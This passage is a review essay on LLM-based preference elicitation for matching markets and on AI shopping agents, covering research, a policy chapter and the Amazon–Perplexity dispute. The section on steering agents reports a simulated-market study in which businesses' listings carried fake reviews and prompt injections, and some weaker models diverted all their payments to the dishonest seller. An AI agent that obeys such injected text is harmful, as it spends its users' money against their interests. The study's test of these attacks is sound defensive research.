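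According to the abstract, participants "prefer LLM-generated matches over simpler alternatives under high congestion". The results do not support this claim as worded, because random serial dictatorship, one of the simpler alternatives, led in the congested condition. They do show that the choices differed between the two conditions by more than chance would explain, and that the Hylland-Zeckhauser market did better when competition was heavy. Part of that improvement may have come from people whose single application had failed, since they had only two tasks to choose from.

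### Is the gain in welfare real?

The claim that the Hylland-Zeckhauser market raises welfare rests on the simulated matches, which the paper presents as histograms without averages, so the size of the gain is unknown. In uncongested markets, random serial dictatorship gave most people their first choice and the Hylland-Zeckhauser market did slightly worse, while the single application left many people with a poor task or none. In congested markets, the Hylland-Zeckhauser market did best, with more people getting tasks near the top of their lists and more having high utilities.

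The researchers used the model's utilities both to run this market and to measure its success. Even if those utilities had been pure noise, the market would have given people tasks with high utilities, and the other two rules, which never used them, would have looked worse. The paper responds that the model agreed strongly with participants about their top-ranked tasks, but some of this agreement is built in because the researchers had fixed the utility of each person's first choice at 1.

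People's own rankings are a better check on the matches, and the Hylland-Zeckhauser market also did well by that measure under congestion. But a market given only everyone's first choice might also place many people at the top of their lists. The paper does not test a version that keeps the first choices and assigns random utilities to all the other tasks, which would show how much the descriptions contributed.

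The blind choices avoid the circularity because people judged the tasks for themselves. But they show only which task a person prefers, while the advantage of the Hylland-Zeckhauser market lies in how much people like what they get. Ann, Bob and Cat all gain from the market on average. Yet if each compared a task from one run of the market with a task from one run of random serial dictatorship, they would prefer the market's task a third of the time and the other task a third of the time, and the tasks would be the same the rest of the time. Even with perfect utilities, the market could do no better than tie with random serial dictatorship in these comparisons.

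So the choices neither confirm nor refute the welfare gain, even though random serial dictatorship had the lead. They show that a sizeable minority liked the model-based match best. A more direct test would be to ask people how much extra pay they would want for swapping one task for another.

No later results have answered this question. Manning's 2026 CV lists "Taste-as-Program: Scalable Preference Elicitation with Artificial Intelligence", by the same three authors, as work in progress, and no text is public.

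### How much a paragraph conveys

Beating random lists is a weak test, since a model can guess that most people like good pay without reading anything about them. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

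Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured what a written description adds to such guesses. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then face 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from different kinds of information:

| What the model knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
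| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| The 13 earlier choices themselves | 74% |

People's own instructions made the model only six points more accurate than its guess about anyone would have been. Two of a person's earlier choices were as useful as the instructions if they came from the less obvious questions. The results for Claude's instructions suggest that the problem is less the use of text than what people leave out of it. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one of the two agents was more accurate for them, 56 per cent chose it, which is not significantly better than chance.

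Gambles are probably harder to describe than tasks that people do every day, so these figures may understate how much the Prolific workers conveyed. They still suggest that a market's designers should ask each person for a few well-chosen decisions along with the paragraph. Rusak and colleagues did this in part by giving the model each person's favorite task.

Sometimes people have no preference to report yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before they could answer. Examples led to a stated preference in 85 per cent of cases, and explanations in 75 per cent. The researchers also built a shopping test with simulated customers who learn what they want from examples and explanations. One model found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when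 given the full preferences at the start, but after five turns of conversation the customer ended up with the right item only 27.6 per cent of the time. In these conversations, no model exceeded 56 per cent in any product category.

The Prolific workers wrote their descriptions before they saw the 50 tasks, but they already knew this kind of work. Rusak and colleagues also suggest using the method for traveling nurses, who choose among thousands of short hospital contracts. A nurse who knows little about most of the hospitals may need to see some offers before writing a useful description.

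### Courses and auctions

Descriptions could save even more effort where people want combinations of things. A student choosing five courses has far too many possible schedules to rank. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let each student write one text. A language model uses it to answer questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer, and a second system, designed to tolerate mistakes, learns the student's utilities from the answers. The researchers prove that the student's true utilities remain a best fit to the answers as long as the language model is right more than half the time. In their tests, it was right at least 71 per cent of the time.

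The value of students' schedules rose by 19.3 per cent compared with using only their standard form entries, and students preferred the new schedule in 74 per cent of cases. An existing method that asks each student 20 questions raised the value by 14.2 per cent. But the students were simulated, and another language model wrote their texts from a full table of their utilities. The instructions that Ellis and Huang collected suggest that real students would leave out much more than the simulated ones. The simulation also had unlimited places on every course, so it did not test whether the method helps when students compete for seats. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) proposes a similar use of natural language for auctions in which people bid on bundles of items.

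### When many traits matter

Annie Liang's *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble with more complex matches, such as those between people. In its model, a person is a point in a space with one dimension per trait, and the best partner is the nearest person. An AI clone is that point with a random error in every trait. Someone can either search a large pool of clones or meet a few people and learn their exact traits.

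Liang proves that some finite number of meetings always beats an unlimited pool of clones (Proposition 1). Seventeen meetings are enough when there is a single trait and errors are small, and two are enough when the number of traits is sufficiently large (Theorem 1). In a simulation with larger errors, two meetings did better than 10,000 clones when there were at least 150 traits.

The result depends on how the errors grow. The error in each trait stays the same size as traits are added, so the total error increases. But the model limits how far apart two people can be overall, so the real differences in each trait shrink. At 150 traits, the error variance is 0.05 per trait, while the variance of the real differences is less than 0.007, so the clones provide very little information. Meeting two people barely helps either, cutting the average distance to the chosen partner from about 0.993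 to 0.990, where 1 is the maximum. The theorem therefore does more to show that complex matches are hard to find by any short search than to support meeting in person.

It also implies that better models could improve matches. A larger pool of clones can help only up to a point, but the expected distance to the best match falls toward zero as the clones' errors vanish. The number of traits also matters less if a few of them predict the rest. Prolific tasks differ mainly in pay, length and type of work, so a paragraph can cover much of what matters. Dating, which Rusak and colleagues also mention as an application, is harder. Liang cites research in which even a broad range of attributes did not predict compatibility well. She also shows that the search favors people whose clones are more accurate, which in a dating market could mean those who describe themselves most fully.

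### Whether the model reports what it knows

Even a model that knows a person's preferences may not report them truthfully. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this with AI agents in simulated markets. Under deferred acceptance, a common rule for assigning school places, the agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But they were not always more truthful under top trading cycles, where lying can never help, than under a variant of deferred acceptance where it sometimes can. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) sets up a related test in which models play students with assigned values for four schools and either submit a full ranking or answer yes-or-no questions about their favorite. Even a rule under which lying never helps may need testing with the particular models that will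 use it.

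## What happens to markets when AI agents search, bargain and buy?

The experiment with Prolific tasks used a model only to report what people wanted. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and three colleagues consider AI agents that would also find the options, negotiate and pay. They wrote the chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on the economics of transformative AI, and all five contributed equally. One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, whose treatment of outside agents has become a test of the argument.

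The title refers to Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy everything they need on a market. A company that often needs translations could hire a different translator for each document, but each time it would have to compare rates, agree on terms, write a contract and check the work. If these transaction costs are high enough, it is cheaper to put a translator on the payroll. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could handle such transactions at very low cost, which would shift the line between what firms do themselves and what they buy, but they do not say in which direction. Cheaper transactions favor buying, but agents could also make it cheaper to manage work inside a firm, and Coase's argument depends on the difference between the two costs.

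The chapter is conceptual and has no formal model or data of its own. It sets aside superintelligence and leaves the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

### Which markets come first

People would use an AI agent to make a better decision, or to make one that is about as good, or even somewhat worse, with far less effort. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents first in markets where they already pay human agents or rely on platforms to find a match, such as real estate, job search, freelance hiring and dating. In these markets the stakes are high, there are many possible partners, or one side has much more experience than the other. For example, someone who buys a home once a decade may face a seller's agent who does deals every week.

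An agent also has to be aligned with its principal, the person or firm it acts for. Shahidi and colleagues divide this problem into learning the principal's preferences and honoring them. Learning can fail because people cannot fully say what they want, or because the agent misreads what they say. A home seller mostly cares about price and speed, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the light in the kitchen. Shahidi and colleagues cite Liang's result on AI clones to argue that small errors add up in such cases, so they expect the complexity of people's preferences to be a key predictor of where agents spread.

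That seems to conflict with their list of early markets, which includes home buying and dating. The two predictions are compatible if early agents mostly search and advise, and people still make the final choice. David Rothschild, a Microsoft researcher who wrote the published comment on the chapter, stresses this distinction. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, he proposes that if an agent only presents options, researchers should compare them with what the person would have found alone. An agent that can commit money needs more care, because misunderstandings do more harm. He also objects that researchers often compare agents with a nearly all-knowing ideal instead of with the people they would assist. When an agent gets someone's preferences wrong, the person may not have known them either.

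Rothschild finds the list of early markets convincing as long as agents work within existing routines. Once companies rebuild their routines around agents, he expects gains from huge numbers of tiny trades, such as purchases of content that costs less than a cent, which no human would take the time to make.

### Whose agent is it?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that users bring to a market and "bowling-shoe" agents, which the market's operator lends to users. An assistant from Anthropic that shops at both Walmart and Amazon would be the user's own, while a shopping assistant that Amazon runs on its site would be a bowling-shoe agent.

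| | Agent the user brings | Agent the platform supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction for the user | Closer to the user's own preferences, more private, compares sites | Easy to start using, has the platform's data and tools |
| Drawback for the user | Costs money and upkeep, and the platform may slow or block it | May steer the user toward what suits the platform, and does not work elsewhere |
| Attraction for the platform | Lower computing costs and less liability | Control over the shopping experience, and a chance to steer purchases |
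| Drawback for the platform | Less data on users, who can leave more easily | High running costs, and users may distrust the agent |

People who bring their own agent to a platform can't be sure it will act in their interest. Software is cheap to copy, so Shahidi and colleagues think many agents could be free and supported by advertising, like search engines. An agent that earns money from sellers would have some of the same conflicts of interest as a platform's agent, even if the user can take it from one platform to another.

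Rothschild doubts that either type will last in its present form. Today's outside agents mostly imitate a person clicking through a website, and businesses resist them. The chatbots on businesses' own sites serve the businesses. He expects consumers to eventually have their own agents, which will deal directly with businesses' agents through channels built for the purpose.

### Does cheaper search lead to better choices?

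The most direct gain the chapter describes is better search. An agent that can read every review and compare every offer would lead buyers to better products, which would give firms more reason to improve what they sell. Companies would also earn less from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't fit how much they call.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents in a simulated market where they acted for both customers and businesses. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or contractor that offered certain items and features, asked the businesses' agents for details, and paid. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. The customer's gain was this value minus the price paid.

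When a perfect search tool returned the three best-matching businesses to each agent, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models still did better than a buyer who knew every menu and price but not which businesses had the required features, so asking questions helped the agents.

But in a market of 100 customers and 300 restaurants, showing agents 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Shahidi and colleagues had expected agents to "search exhaustively where humans must sample", but these agents did not. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the losses is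 probably out of date. The result still shows that easy search does not help unless the agent makes use of it, and that whoever runs the search tool can decide much of the outcome.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect bargaining to change, because an agent doesn't get bored or run out of time. It could start negotiating for a summer rental more than a year ahead, with many landlords at once. This gives it an advantage over a human landlord, but not over landlords who also use agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in a companion chapter, *An Economy of AI Agents*, that people can choose how stubborn their agents are, and that a stubborn agent gets a better deal from a flexible one. If everyone chooses a stubborn agent for this reason, the agents may fail to agree on deals that would have benefited both sides.

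### Can sellers still steer an agent?

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be hard to influence with uninformative advertising or with nudges, meaning page designs that push people toward certain choices. Bansal and colleagues tested cruder forms of influence. They gave some businesses descriptions that contained fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Other descriptions contained prompt injections aimed at the customers' agents.

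Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. A business's position in the search results also had little effect on the leading models, though it strongly affects human shoppers. That supports the chapter's expectation for capable models, but people who use a cheap or old agent would be less protected.

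In the same study, every model tested was biased towards the first proposal it received. Agents usually accepted that proposal, in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and seldom accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, accepting the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. If real agents behaved like this, businesses would do better to invest in fast replies than in good offers. The bias may also help explain why longer search results led to worse choices, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a bad offer first.

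So an agent can resist the tricks that work on people and still be easy to steer. Shahidi and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they also predict that platforms will design pages to influence agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) likewise expect sellers to use their own agents to adjust listings to what buyers' agents respond to. They built a mock online shop where researchers can randomly change features of the page and measure how an agent's choices change. Such experiments can detect influence even when tastes differ and no single purchase is right, which the restaurant orders could not do.

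Hadfield and Koh note that agents' mistakes need not distort prices in large markets if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Mistakes do distort prices if many agents err in the same direction. The preference for first proposals appeared in every model, so it would not average out.

### What if everyone has an agent?

An agent that writes a tailored job application in seconds helps the first applicant who uses it. But if all applicants use one, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues cite research and press reports that this is already happening. Such congestion is an externality, a harm that each user imposes on others without compensating them.

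*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* (Rohit Krishnan and a co-author, 2026) simulates the problem in a market for services such as home repairs. Each customer had six numbers describing how much they cared about different qualities in a provider. The platform inferred these numbers from either a standard form or free text. Free text interpreted by a language model led to better matches than the form, and most of the benefit came from the interpretation rather than from follow-up questions.

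In the simulation, every customer then got an agent that could message providers. Providers received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 to 2 per cent, and net welfare fell by 88 per cent. Adding money and prices, which let customers signal how much they wanted a provider, restored most of the lost welfare.

These figures imply that a provider who once answered 48 of 100 requests would now answer 10 of 500. If providers had sent as many replies as before, the response rate would have fallen only to about 10 per cent. The simulated providers sent far fewer replies in total, so the 88 per cent depends on how the simulation represents overload. The study shows how congestion could eliminate the benefits of better matching, but it does not estimate how much real markets would lose.

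Many economists expected the internet to make prices for the same goods converge, but this largely didn't happen. Shahidi and colleagues offer several reasons why AI agents may not make prices converge either. Firms could make prices harder to compare. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because buyers find the version that suits them best and will pay more for it.

Agents could also make personalized pricing easier. If a buyer's agent reveals how much the buyer wants something, the seller can charge close to the most that person would pay. More trades may then take place, but the seller may keep most of the gain. An agent therefore has reason to conceal preferences when it bargains, even though the matching rules in the previous section work best when people reveal them in full.

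### Rules designed for agents

Shahidi and colleagues propose several changes to how markets work. One is proof of personhood, which lets a website confirm that an account belongs to a unique human. The World Foundation, for example, has built a system that scans people's irises. Requiring a login is not enough, since one person can open many accounts and let agents run them. Proof of personhood would let a platform limit how many messages each person can send, though, like a login, it wouldn't reveal whether a human or an agent is typing. It would need very wide adoption to be useful.

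Another proposal is to charge for agents' traffic, on the principle that whoever causes a cost should pay for it. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, has introduced a feature that lets site owners charge AI crawlers for access. Krishnan's simulation supports the general idea, but the scarce resource there was providers' attention, and a fee that only covers a website's computing costs may be too small to protect that attention. Charges in real money also favor the rich, who can afford to send messages they care little about. The Hylland-Zeckhauser market avoids this by giving everyone the same budget of artificial money.

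Agents could also supply the full rankings that some matching rules require. Deferred acceptance, the rule for assigning school places, could then match workers with employers. It guarantees that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The chapter's evidence that this is practical comes from the experiment with taste descriptions, but that experiment tested other rules and left the gain in welfare uncertain. Krishnan's simulation gives some further support, because better information about customers made the platform's matching more competitive with individual search.

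The most original proposal would let people get answers to questions they are afraid to ask. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but worry about what the employer will infer. If all applicants commit their agents in advance to ask every legally permitted question, and the agents pass on only the relevant answers, asking no longer reveals anything about the applicant. This works only if nearly everyone takes part, because if only applicants who care about leave used such an agent, employers could infer their interest from its use.

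The chapter mostly leaves questions of regulation open, including whether the user or the developer should be liable when an agent makes a costly mistake. It describes the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers software and its updates, as the most advanced attempt so far to address liability. It also warns that firms could use data about people's behavior against them, for instance by offering a lower salary to someone who seems to be pregnant. The chapter favors rules that protect users' ability to move their agents between platforms, but notes that platforms may invest less in their data if others can use it for free.

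### Do platforms let outside agents in?

The chapter warns that platforms might restrict outside agents and push users toward agents the platforms prefer. Amazon sued Perplexity to restrict one such agent, the Comet browser's assistant, which can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but a federal appeals court lifted it on August 4, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains.

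The judges based their ruling on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or Californian anti-hacking law. They also thought Amazon's argument that the assistant might not pick the best product or price was weak.

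The decision is narrow, and a court might treat an agent differently if it acted more independently or connected to Amazon from its developer's servers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. In a comment on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points out that the court left Amazon free to set rules in its terms of service, and asks whether Amazon could now take legal action against the shoppers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity on September 10.

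Amazon still blocked agents by other means after losing in court. Later that month it blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). It also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026) reported that Shopify, which provides online stores for other merchants, welcomed Muse. In November, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) still described a split between retail sites that accept outside agents and those that block them.

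This split fits the incentives that Shahidi and colleagues describe. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and would lose much if another company's agent decided what its customers see. Shopify depends more on its merchants' sales, wherever the buyers come from. But the split counts against the chapter's more hopeful scenario, in which agents compare all the options. An agent that can't access Amazon has to leave out a very large seller or have the user check it by hand.

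The events also support Rothschild's view that agents that imitate human clicks are a poor foundation for this kind of market. His alternative needs even more cooperation from businesses, which would have to open channels for outside agents. He warns that platforms could lock in their customers and take a disproportionate share of the gains by restricting communication between agents. Bansal and colleagues ruled out such restrictions in their simulated market by letting every agent find and contact every other. Their near-optimal results therefore come from a more open market than shoppers faced in late 2026.
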